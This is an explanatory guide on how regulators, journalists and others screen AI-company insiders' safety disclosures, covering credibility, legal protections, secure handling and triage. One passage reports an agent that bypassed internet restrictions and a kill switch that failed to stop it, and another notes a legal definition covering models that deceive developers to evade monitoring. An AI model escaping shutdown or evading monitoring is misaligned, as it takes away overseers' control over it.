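# Screening insiders who offer information about AI developers' safety practices

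## What insiders offer, and how screening can go wrong

Employees, contractors and former staff of AI companies sometimes offer outsiders information about how their company tests, secures and releases its models. Screening means deciding whether to believe such a person (the source) and what to do with the information. The person or organisation that receives the information (the recipient) does the screening, and may be a regulator, a legislator's office, a journalist, an independent evaluator of AI models, or an organisation that supports whistleblowers. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, whether or not the suspicion is correct.

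Recipients consider insiders' offers because most of what outsiders know about a developer's safety work comes from the developer, largely through safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which tests and safeguards its models need before further training or release. OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. A system card is the report a company publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The company therefore writes both its safety rules and the report on whether it followed them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry, including safety practices and testing before release. They expect whistleblowers with legal protection to add to what developers disclose.

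Outsiders can test a released model, but they need someone who was there to tell them which tests the company ran before release, on which version, for how long, and what managers did with a bad result.

Recipients differ in what they can do with the information. A regulator can demand records and impose penalties where a statute gives it those powers. A legislator's office can question a company in public and can, slowly, change the law. A journalist can't compel anyone to answer but can publish. An independent evaluator understands the tests and may be able to repeat one, though it often depends on the developer's goodwill for access to the model. A support organisation finds the source a lawyer and helps them choose among the other recipients, but usually doesn't investigate.

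The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is one such support organisation, and its collection of 22 insider cases at AI and other technology companies includes several of these routes. Lukasz Krupski's safety reports about Tesla went to US regulators and, according to AIWI, contributed to a recall of two million vehicles. Shane Jones took his concerns about Microsoft's image generator to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. After journalists published an internal Meta policy that let chatbots hold romantic conversations with minors, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies. AIWI's claims about influence call for some caution because it is on the insiders' side and did not ask the companies for their accounts. For example, it credits one man's refusal to sign an OpenAI exit agreement with influencing several laws, but says further down the same page that the direct link is unknown.

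### Events, documents, judgements and predictions

A source may describe an event they witnessed, such as a manager cancelling a test on Tuesday, which records or other witnesses can confirm or refute. They may also hand over a document, such as the Meta policy, which does not depend on anyone's memory but may be a forgery or an abandoned draft. A source may also use their expertise to make a professional judgement, for instance that the testing is too limited for a model this capable. Nobody can look up whether a judgement is right, so a recipient can do little more than ask what it rests on and whether other competent people share it. Sources may also make predictions, which can never be refuted unless they come with a date or a measurable outcome.

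Insiders who speak under their own names have tended to offer more judgement than detail. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping AI systems to human intentions, resigned in May 2024, saying the company had prioritized "shiny products" over safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril" (Tech Brew, 2026, *One exit after another*). Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter about recklessness in the industry, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised them for giving few details.

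That complaint is fair, but the letter was itself about confidentiality agreements that kept the signatories from talking. Vagueness is weak evidence against a source who has signed such an agreement. Consistent with this, AIWI finds the anonymous disclosures in its collection more specific about operations than the named ones. One specific claim concerns computing power. OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a safety team in 2023, and the New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got around 1–2%. The pledge is public, and outsiders could check the 1–2% figure against usage records if they could get them.

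David Robinson is a useful example because he offers a mix of these kinds and his identity is not in doubt. He left OpenAI after three and a half years and on 3 October 2026 published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, in The Indian Express, reports that he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. Outsiders can check much of this, because OpenAI's system cards are public and Joshua Achiam, who still works at the company, has publicly described what Robinson was like as a colleague.

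Robinson also pointed to an incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself), in the words of Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. This matches OpenAI's account of a training run on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. So the statement holds up. But OpenAI had published its report before the essay came out, and Robinson may have relied on it, in which case a recipient who treated the two as independent support would be counting one account twice.

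Another of Robinson's statements can be only partly checked. He wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or nuclear reactors run without melting down. Professional biographies would show whether OpenAI employs such people, but even if it does, his statement could still be true because he wrote only about colleagues he had met. This distinction is quickly lost when others repeat the claim. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Robinson in full in his newsletter, thezvi, but next to the quotation he states without qualification that OpenAI does not hire such experts. Anyone screening a claim therefore needs the source's exact words, including any qualifications.

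The essay's central claim is an expert opinion. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this alongside the company's answer that it is tightening security and working more with outside testers. Both claims can be true. In the radio interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that the company's safety and rigour were "not in the right ballpark". No record will confirm that judgement, because it depends on how much care is enough.

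A recipient can look at who agrees with the critique. Achiam said its core was correct, that professional safety engineering from other fields has not taken enough root in AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed and regretted helping to spread the idea of "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing systems and fixing problems as they emerge. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success. Achiam's response probably deserves the most weight of the three, because he was still an employee when he criticised his employer's field of work.

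Robinson's predictions are even harder to use. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him, via TechCrunch, as writing that trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". He gave no rate or date, and failures had already happened, so one more would hardly test his prediction. He placed his larger fear, that people lose control of a system able to resist shutdown, "a little ways out".

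How much Robinson's opinion should count also depends on what he was able to see. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, a writer looking for a reliable narrator notes that Robinson is neither a programmer nor a data scientist and that he led the people who wrote the documentation. Someone who assembles system cards presumably hears from every testing team and may know better than any single engineer what the company left out, but is less able to say whether an engineer built a particular barrier properly. The writer also suspects that Robinson absorbed some of the company's assumptions during his three years there, which is a reason not to treat agreement among colleagues as fully independent.

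### An invented case and four questions

Robinson's readers knew his name and job, and most of the facts he relied on were already public. Recipients often start with much less. Suppose an engineer at an AI company writes to a recipient who hasn't asked for information (an unsolicited disclosure). The engineer says the company released a model before finishing the biological-weapons test that its own safety policy requires, and attaches a screenshot. This example is fictional, but AIWI's anonymous cases include similar reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of models than the ones it released. The insiders added that when testers had six months, they found some dangerous capabilities only after two.

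Outsiders can check part of the engineer's claim. The safety framework is public, so anyone can read whether it requires the test before release, and the release date is public too. The only part they can't check is whether the test was complete by that date, which the company knows. Four questions bear on this, and screening goes better when the recipient considers them separately.

| Question | In the engineer's case | What a "yes" leaves open |
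|---|---|---|
| Is the person who they say they are? | Does this engineer exist and work at the company, and is this really them? | Whether they had anything to do with the test |
| Could they have known this? | Did their work give them access, meaning an opportunity to see or hear how the test was going? | Whether they understood what they saw |
| Is the evidence authentic? | Does the screenshot show a real, unaltered page from the company's systems? | Whether the page was accurate and up to date |
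| Is the claim true? | Did the company release the model with the required test incomplete? | Whether the model is dangerous |

People often confuse whether a source is who they claim to be, whether a document is authentic, and whether a claim is true, usually by letting a good answer to one question stand in for the rest. A staff badge proves employment, but it doesn't show that a screenshot is real. People also let a bad answer to one question count against the others, and this mistake is easier to miss. A frightened engineer might give a false name and tell the truth about whether the company finished a safety test. Another might have seen the real page but, worried that the company logs screenshots, mocked one up at home from memory to support a true claim. A recipient who caught the forgery would have good reason to distrust the sender but still wouldn't know whether the company had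 finished the test.

The last row of the table is important because even a fully proven claim would show only that the company broke its own policy, and the model might still be harmless. A recipient who announces that the company has released a bioweapons risk has added a judgement that the engineer never offered.

### Who might have written the message

The engineer may be sincere and correct, but honest mistakes are easy to make in AI development. For example, a contractor may have finished the test on another system, or the framework may let the company carry over results from a closely related model. The April 2025 reports suggest another source of confusion, which arises when staff test one version of a model and the company releases a later one. An engineer can then honestly write that nobody tested the released model, and a spokesperson can honestly reply that the company did the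 test, because they mean different versions by "the model".

The engineer may instead have a grievance, perhaps because a manager passed them over for promotion or the company dismissed them. A grievance can lead someone to exaggerate, but it can also lead them to finally report something real, and sometimes it comes after the report. All six named insiders in AIWI's collection tried internal channels first, and Krupski faced surveillance and sanctions after he raised his concerns at Tesla. Someone who met him at that stage would find him angry, partly as a result of having reported.

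A fabricator invents the information or the evidence for it, perhaps for money or attention, or because they believe the company is dangerous and any means of attacking it is justified. A plant is a source whom someone else sends or uses to mislead, discredit or spy on the recipient. A company investigating leaks might use a plant to learn who else has been talking, or a company's opponent might use one to get a critic to publish something false. Plants are hard to screen out because they can bring true information, at least at first, to earn trust.

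How often each of these occurs among AI insiders is unknown. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, all from public sources, and reports that the company changed something in each of the six named cases. These figures can't establish a success rate, because such a collection omits a fabricator whom a reporter turned away after two phone calls or an honest engineer whose email nobody answered.

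### Believing a false report, dismissing a true one

A recipient can believe a false report or dismiss a true one. If the engineer is wrong and a newspaper prints the story, the company suffers first, along with any employee whom readers can identify as the person accused of skipping the test. The story also harms the newspaper, and the next insider will face warier editors and a company that can dismiss the claims more easily. If a regulator opens a case on a false report, its staff spend months they could have spent on a true one.

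If the engineer is right and nobody acts, the harm falls mostly on the public, who never hear of the problem and are exposed to a model whose dangers the company had not finished measuring. The engineer also suffers, having taken a considerable risk for nothing. According to AIWI, the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million of equity, 85% of his family's net worth, when he refused to sign the exit agreement, and Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but still cannot find work. In the weeks around Robinson's departure, OpenAI dismissed three researchers over what Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* describes as policy violations involving sensitive information.

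Recipients are also more likely to hear about a false story they published than a true tip they dismissed. The company will complain loudly about the story, which will have the recipient's name on it, but nobody may ever notice the dismissed email. Recipients who learn only from the mistakes they hear about will therefore drift towards dismissing too much, though competition for a scoop pushes reporters towards accepting too much.

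How sure a recipient needs to be before acting depends on how the harm of dismissing a true report compares with the harm of acting on a false one. If the first harm is nine times the second, and *p* is the probability that the report is true, acting does less expected harm when 9*p* > 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is above one in ten. The nine is only an example, and the real ratio depends on the action. Writing back to the engineer with a few careful questions wastes about an hour if the report is false, so even a doubtful message can justify it. Publishing the company's name could do lasting damage if the report is false, so it needs far better evidence.

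## Receiving an unsolicited disclosure

A careless reply to the engineer can do harm. The engineer may have used an office laptop, may not have spoken to a lawyer, and may be about to send more files. The recipient should spend the first hours making the exchange safe before asking about the biological-weapons test.

### The first hours

The recipient should first ask the source to continue from a personal device over an encrypted service such as Signal. Koivula and Koch warn in their guide to the European Union's whistleblowing rules that employers may monitor work email and devices. If the engineer wrote from a work address, the company's servers already hold the message, and a reply from a regulator or a newspaper would draw attention to it, so the recipient should use another way to reach the engineer if they can find one. Either way, the first reply should be short and not mention the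 company, the model or the test.

The recipient then says what it can promise, which is usually less than the source would like. On *Third Opinion*, the page describing its anonymous question service for insiders, AIWI warns that "100% security is never possible" because it can secure only its own side of the connection. Public bodies also have legal limits. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, lets the state's Attorney General pass an employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but exempts the report from the California Public Records Act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The Attorney General's office can therefore promise that a newspaper won't get the report through a records request, but not that the report will stay within the office. No recipient can promise that the company won't work out who wrote, because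 perhaps only six people knew about, for example, an unfinished test.

The source should next talk to a lawyer who works for neither the company nor the recipient, ideally before sending anything more. A newspaper's lawyer protects the newspaper, and according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI's whistleblower channels run through the same legal team that would have to respond for the company. AIWI puts insiders in touch with specialist lawyers and says that most seek support "(far) too late". A lawyer may well tell the source to stop talking, and the recipient would then lose the case or the story. That loss matters, but the source could lose a job or face a lawsuit.

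The recipient logs what arrived, when and how, keeps the original message and attachment unaltered, and works on copies. The log should include every promise and question the recipient puts to the source, because a later dispute may depend on whether the recipient asked for a document or only received it. How long to keep these records depends on the recipient's job. AIWI deletes conversations after 21 days without activity, which suits a service that only gives advice. A regulator that may take a company to court has to keep the evidence for much longer.

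The recipient should open the screenshot only on a computer with no network connection. Attachments can carry malicious software, and some files contact a server when opened, which reveals where and when they were opened. AIWI's staff use Qubes OS, an operating system that divides one computer into separate compartments. They cut the untrusted compartments off from the network or route them through Tor, which hides where a connection comes from. A spare laptop with its wireless switched off provides much of the same protection. Nobody should paste the engineer's message into a commercial chatbot, which might belong to the company the message is about. AIWI advises insiders to disguise their writing style with a language model that runs on their own computer, so some genuine messages will read as if a machine wrote them.

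Few people should know who the source is. At the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, three staff members receive all whistleblower reports and need the person's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). A smaller recipient can keep the name in one file and the claim in another, and show colleagues only the claim. Removing the name may not be enough. AIWI asks insiders to imagine a knowledgeable teammate reading their question and trying to guess who wrote it. The engineer's screenshot could easily fail that test, since it may show a username, a time, or a page that few people open.

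### Reporting channels and what they let a recipient ask

Several organisations already run channels for AI insiders, and a recipient may want to send the engineer to one of them or copy how it works. The European Commission's AI Office opened one, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of other AI systems that the Office supervises. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as eligible. They can attach documents, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An engineer in California may use the tool, but EU protection against retaliation covers only people whose contracts fall under EU law. AIWI thinks well of the design, but it advised on the channel's policies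 and says it can't verify the protections in practice.

The Office also has a complaints form, which the engineer could easily pick by mistake. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may use this form, even without a professional connection. But the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* requires a name and contact details, and it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. Those articles set duties for providers of general-purpose models, so the engineer would lose their anonymity and probably have the complaint rejected.

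The EU Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 law that member states had to write into national legislation, sets deadlines of seven days for acknowledging a report and three months for giving feedback, or six in exceptional cases. The AI Office has set itself a similar timetable, which Pingen gives as seven working days to confirm receipt, fourteen working days to say whether the case falls within its powers, and three to six months for feedback. Deadlines help to keep sources talking. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that without them people tend to assume that nobody will act, which it calls the main deterrent to whistleblowing.

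The Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, when the AI Office also began enforcing the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Until then, the Commission warned insiders that the law didn't protect them from retaliation if their report broke a non-disclosure agreement. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* reproduces that warning. AIWI thought the gap was narrower, because it regards the AI Act as a product-safety law and the Directive already covered breaches of such laws.

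It is too early to know how well the new protection works. The deadline for replying to someone who reported on the first day is 2 November, or February 2027 in an exceptional case. The protection also depends on national law. Before the change, Koivula and Koch expected some member states to lag, and cited a 2024 Commission report finding that several national versions of the Directive needed improvement.

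In California, SB 53 prohibits a developer from stopping a covered employee from giving information to the Attorney General or a federal authority, or retaliating against one who does, according to analysts for the state Legislature. The engineer's lawyer should check that the engineer's job meets the act's definition of a covered employee. A contractor won't meet it. An earlier version of the bill protected contractors, but another analysis for the Legislature lists their removal among the amendments.

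Members of the public can also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but an unfinished test isn't one. The law limits that term to events such as a death after a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. The form has to ask for little more than a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, and the Office doesn't have to review the public's reports. SB 53 also requires employers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees who use it get monthly updates, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), and directors see quarterly summaries unless the report implicates them.

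SB 53 also requires a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to comply with its own published safety framework. If the framework requires the biological-weapons test before release, the engineer is alleging a violation of state law, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Before SB 53, skipping the test might have broken no law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written while the bill was pending, describes a company that releases a model after its own tests show that the model can help make bioweapons. California's general whistleblower statute covers only violations of a law or regulation, so it would not have protected an employee who reported this.

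In AIWI's Third Opinion, the insider asks the questions instead. They submit a question that contains no confidential information and doesn't identify them or their employer. AIWI's staff help them refine it, often in an anonymous call with the camera off. The staff then recruit independent experts who agree to keep the question confidential, and pass on the answers over several weeks. The engineer could have asked when a developer may reasonably carry over test results from a closely related model, and might have learned that there was nothing to report. An insider who is still worried can then go to a support organisation where legal privilege covers what they say.

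AIWI asks only what type of organisation the person works for and whether they are honestly looking for help, so it can't judge whether a claim is true and doesn't try to. But it also offers the service to journalists and attorneys, so a reporter with the engineer's message could use it to find out whether the omission would matter, without showing anyone the screenshot.

### What the law allows each recipient to take

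A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished test results could well qualify. In the United States, someone who wrongfully discloses a trade secret risks a lawsuit or criminal charges, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes an exception in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). According to LawAI, a person has immunity for disclosing a trade secret confidentially to an attorney or, "either directly or indirectly", to a federal, state or local official, if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

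So the engineer would have this immunity when writing in confidence to California's Attorney General about a breach of SB 53, but not when sending the same message to a reporter. A general worry that the company tests too little might not be covered either, because it isn't a suspected violation of law. LawAI's example of disclosing "indirectly" is going through a lawyer. A support organisation may not qualify as a go-between, so it should get legal advice before telling a source that they are covered.

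| Recipient | Does the US trade-secret immunity cover the source? | Does EU law protect the source from retaliation? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yes, if the source tells it in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation of law | Yes, if the source had reasonable cause to believe the report was true |
| Journalist | No | Only in some cases, for example when an earlier report got no proper response within three months, or when the danger is imminent |
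| Non-profit | Only if the person who receives the secret is an attorney | Under the same conditions as for a journalist, on Koivula and Koch's definition of public disclosure |

Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* groups journalists and non-profits together as outsiders, who are neither the employer nor the relevant government body. American law gives sources little protection when they go to such outsiders. Ganz and Koch call legal protection for public disclosures "unprecedented in the US" and advise legislators against including it, although they want stronger laws. Bullock and Arnold (2025) note in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from 2025, covers reports to government officials or inside the company, but probably not to the media or watchdog groups.

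Non-disclosure agreements increase the difference. SB 53 overrides them for a covered employee who goes to the Attorney General, but an engineer who talks to a newspaper may still breach one. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but few engineers will want to go to court to find out whether theirs is enforceable.

A journalist can still be a reasonable choice. A regulator may lack the technical staff to understand the report, which Ganz and Koch want legislators to fix, and a newspaper can publish while an agency is still deciding whether the case is its responsibility. But before accepting anything more, the journalist should tell the engineer that reporting the same facts elsewhere would give them better protection.

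### What to refuse or hand to a lawyer

The engineer claims that the company hadn't finished a test by a certain date. A recipient can investigate that without most of the sensitive material an insider might offer, and should say so before a well-meaning source sends that material.

A recipient should begin by refusing any model weights or code. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model produces, so anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's weights by hiring one of the rival's employees. Storing weights would also make the recipient a target for thieves, and the recipient couldn't use them to determine whether somebody finished a test in March.

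Hazardous detail is harder to avoid in this case, because the records of a biological-weapons test may contain the questions and the model's answers, and those answers could help someone build a weapon. The recipient can ask for the test's name, dates and status, and tell the engineer to leave out its contents and any working instructions for a cyberattack.

A memo from the company's lawyers about whether it could release the model is probably privileged, so the law protects its confidentiality as advice between lawyer and client. Koivula and Koch note that the EU Directive doesn't override this. Anyone who realises they are reading such a memo should stop, even though it might show what managers knew, and pass it to their own lawyer, who can decide whether it would compromise a later case. A lawyer should also handle information that could move a share price, such as an unannounced release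 date. Until then, nobody on the recipient's staff should trade on it or mention it to anyone who might.

The recipient should also decline anything the source would have to break into a system to get, such as files in a colleague's account or in a folder the source isn't authorized to open. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosing a secret, but not breaking in to get it, which may be a crime.

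If material arrives before anyone can refuse it, the recipient should stop opening files, note what came and when, and call a lawyer before forwarding, returning or deleting anything. Deleting it can look like destroying evidence, even if the recipient meant to act responsibly.

Receiving a disclosure would be easier if everyone knew the limits beforehand. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a future in which countries check each other's compliance with rules on AI, and propose that developers and inspectors agree in advance on what employees may disclose. Employees could describe a possible violation in general terms and give leads for further investigation, but couldn't digitally transfer models, data or code outside a system built to keep them confidential. The developer and inspectors could also agree on which questions inspectors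 may ask, so that employees could tell the developer if inspectors pressed them for its secrets.

Much of this depends on the company's cooperation, which a recipient of an unsolicited disclosure doesn't have. The check on inspectors would be dangerous for the insider here, because a company that asks its staff what an outsider wanted to know will soon find out who spoke to one. Baker and colleagues would reduce that danger by sending all the relevant employees to the inspectors for visits of equal length, but the company would have to agree to this too. A recipient can act alone by publishing limits on what it will accept. AIWI already does this with its rule against confidential information, and a newsroom or regulator could say on its contact page that it doesn't want weights, code or hazardous detail.

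### Receiving and asking

Someone who receives a document a source has already taken is in a better legal position than someone who asked for it to be taken. In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, partly because he had played no part in the recording. A recipient who asks for a file, or explains how to get it unnoticed, has a much weaker claim to have played no part in taking it. The Court left open whether the same protection extends to trade secrets, so a newspaper can't assume that the ruling covers an engineer's screenshot. If government officials ask an employee to search company files, the employee may count as an agent of the government, and constitutional limits on searches may then apply.

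Asking can also expose the source. Koivula and Koch warn that an employer may detect screenshots on work equipment, and they consider a photo from a personal phone with its Wi-Fi off generally safer. The engineer has already taken a screenshot, so the company may have a record of it. Going back for the full test log could create a second record for leak investigators to match with the first. The source may also lose legal protection by removing or deleting files improperly. The recipient shouldn't pass on the tip about phones, because explaining how to photograph a page without detection comes close to asking for the photograph. The engineer's lawyer can decide whether to give that advice.

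It is safer to ask what the engineer already knows ("How did you learn that the test was unfinished?") than to ask the engineer to fetch something ("Can you get us the log?"). Even then, a conscientious engineer may go back to the files to check a date, so the recipient should say outright that a rough answer from memory is fine.

A first reply to the engineer might read:

> Thank you for writing. Please don't reply from a work device or account. If you want to continue, please use the secure form on our website from a personal device. Only two people here will know who you are, but we can't promise that nobody else will work it out, and a court could order us to hand over what we hold. Before you tell us more, please speak to a lawyer who works for neither your employer nor us. Our website lists some who charge nothing. We aren't asking you for documents, so please don't look up, copy or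 delete anything for us.

The reply doesn't reveal whether the recipient believes the engineer, and someone reading it over the engineer's shoulder wouldn't learn which company or model it concerned. A regulator would add when the engineer can expect an answer. A journalist would add that the trade-secret immunity doesn't cover what the engineer tells a newspaper, and a non-profit would state whether the person replying is an attorney.

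The recipient then logs the message, opens the screenshot on the isolated machine, and checks it for biological detail or a visible username before showing it to a colleague. If the engineer never writes again, the recipient can still compare the company's published framework with the model's release date and system card without putting the engineer at further risk.

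## Deciding which disclosures to pursue first

The engineer's message probably isn't the only one in the inbox. A recipient who gets ten messages in a week and has time to look into three must choose among them before knowing which are true. The choice is easier if the recipient asks only which quick check to do next and decides later what to believe.

In the engineer's case, that check is a ten-minute look at the company's safety framework. If the framework doesn't require the biological-weapons test before release, the claim is wrong as written and the recipient has lost little time. If it does, the next step is to check whether the system card reports results for the test, lists it as unfinished or omits it. Half a day's work on the claim makes sense only after both checks.

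### What to look for in a first reading

The recipient judges severity by how bad things would be if the claim were true, however doubtful it seems. A claim that a publicly available model might help someone make a biological weapon ranks near the top. But a fabricator can invent a catastrophe as easily as a minor problem. A severe claim therefore justifies a quick check the same day, though not yet a week of work.

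Urgency depends on what the recipient would lose by waiting. A release planned for Thursday is a good reason to start now, and so is a source whose last day at the company is Friday. If an engineer reports a problem with a model that is already out, the public's exposure grows by the week, but a two-day delay changes little. Sources sometimes set their own deadlines ("publish tonight or I go elsewhere"), which is a reason to reply quickly, but the recipient should check the claim just as carefully.

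The recipient can judge how specific a disclosure is by counting the statements that a record could refute. "They rushed the safety testing" contains none, while "The test was still running on the day of release" contains at least one and would be more specific if the insider named the test and the model version. Length is a poor guide, especially now that a language model can fill a page with plausible detail in seconds.

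A message with few details may still be worth pursuing. Welch and Stubben (2020), in *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing*, found that such reports were particularly useful to companies in avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers explained to them that some employees write very little at first to see who answers, then tell the whole story once they trust someone. The finding is a correlation across companies, but it's enough to justify sending one careful question before closing a serious message that lacks detail.

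At this stage, screeners assess access by taking the source's word about their job and asking whether someone in that job could have known what the source claims. A member of the testing team could easily know that a test was unfinished. A recruiter might know too, but would have to explain how.

The recipient also asks whether a record exists that would settle the matter, and who holds it. The company's test log would settle the engineer's claim, so the same message can deserve higher priority at a regulator with the power to demand that log than at a newspaper. This criterion favours narrow, well-documented claims. David Robinson's opinion that OpenAI takes too little care would rank low, and a recipient who followed the criterion strictly would never look at a company's culture.

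It's better to start with the severe claims and do the quickest check that could raise or lower the priority of one of them. Giving each message marks out of five and adding them up could rank a lurid claim that nobody can check above a modest one that someone could settle in ten minutes. When the recipient stops working on a message, they should log it as "not pursued", with the reason, rather than "false", because another insider may write about the same test six months later.

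### How the largest programme copes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to a successful case. It wants information that is "specific, timely and credible", according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*, which is similar to the criteria above. The SEC received 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). The following year, it received about 27,000 tips and gave awards to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

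The SEC paid awards to 48 people and received about 27,000 tips, but that ratio of fewer than one in 500 doesn't measure how many tips were true. An award requires penalties above $1 million, so a true report of a smaller fraud earns nothing. The information must also be original and lead to the case, which excludes people who correctly reported something the staff already knew. The SEC pays only after a case succeeds, so most of the 48 probably sent their tips in earlier years. Two individuals also sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips.

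The same two people had sent more than 14,000 tips the year before. Excluding their tips, the number rose from under 11,000 to about 15,000, an increase of more than a third, while the published total rose by only 8%. The SEC can permanently bar someone who files three or more frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. But this rule doesn't stop someone who sends thousands of tips and never claims an award.

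Platt (2023), in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, counted 49 whistleblower tips per working day in 2021 and called the sorting process "entirely shrouded in secrecy", though some of the staffing is public. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *The SEC Can Further Strengthen the Tips Complaints and Referrals Program* (2021) describes an early stage with three full-time staff and a later one with thirteen full-time and two part-time staff. They also handle complaints and referrals that don't come from whistleblowers. InvestmentNews' *SEC enforcement haul hits $17.9B* reports a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025. If three people still do the early sorting, each has about 70 items a day and less than seven minutes per item, although they can presumably clear the two prolific senders' tips much faster.

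Beri and Baker report Platt's criticism that 30 to 50 employees are far too few to handle tens of thousands of tips, and they want any future whistleblower office for AI to have more staff. The SEC's shortage may have grown. After the agency's workforce cuts in 2025, Congress's audit office, GAO, interviewed 61 SEC employees, and 48 raised concerns about the effects. However, these employees came from across the agency, not specifically from the staff who sort tips.

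Platt argues that the SEC copes by leaving much of the sorting to private lawyers. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Alexander Platt on the Whistleblower Industrial Complex* summarises his evidence that tipsters with lawyers do significantly better than those without, and that lawyers who used to work at the SEC do better than almost anyone. Part of the gap is probably because lawyers take only strong cases, but lawyers also know how to write a tip that a tired reader will finish. An engineer without a lawyer may have better evidence but present it badly, so a recipient should try to sort messages by what they claim and ignore how well they are written.

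### Which reports investigators confirm

Company hotlines offer more useful figures than the SEC because someone usually investigates each report and records the result. The accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than two million reports made to over 1,000 listed US companies from 2004 to 2017. They asked, among other things, whether second-hand reports are as unreliable as their reputation suggests. Until 2019, the whistleblowing form for US intelligence agencies said that the inspector general needed first-hand information to find an urgent concern credible.

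Stubben and Welch report in *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) that managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate a second-hand report than a first-hand one, the opposite of what that form would suggest. If managers confirmed 40 in every 100 first-hand reports, they would confirm about 59 in every 100 second-hand ones. Welch explains in an article for CFO, a site for finance executives, that "second-hand" includes reports from people who heard about misconduct from someone, overheard it, or came across a document by accident. A report from an engineer on another team who stumbled on a page showing the unfinished test would count.

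One explanation is that people often report petty things that happened to them but rarely pass on a colleague's petty complaint. Another is that those closest to serious wrongdoing keep quiet because they fear punishment for their own part in it, so someone less involved reports it instead. Both could easily apply at an AI company. For example, an engineer who signed off an unfinished test has more to lose by reporting it than a colleague who wasn't involved.

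But managers may also believe second-hand reports more readily. Experiments in *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) suggest that managers suspect self-interest behind first-hand reports and assume that people pass on only legitimate concerns. If so, whether a report is marked "substantiated" depends partly on what managers find believable. The size of the effect is also unclear, since Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) gives "nearly twice as likely" for what appear to be the same two million reports.

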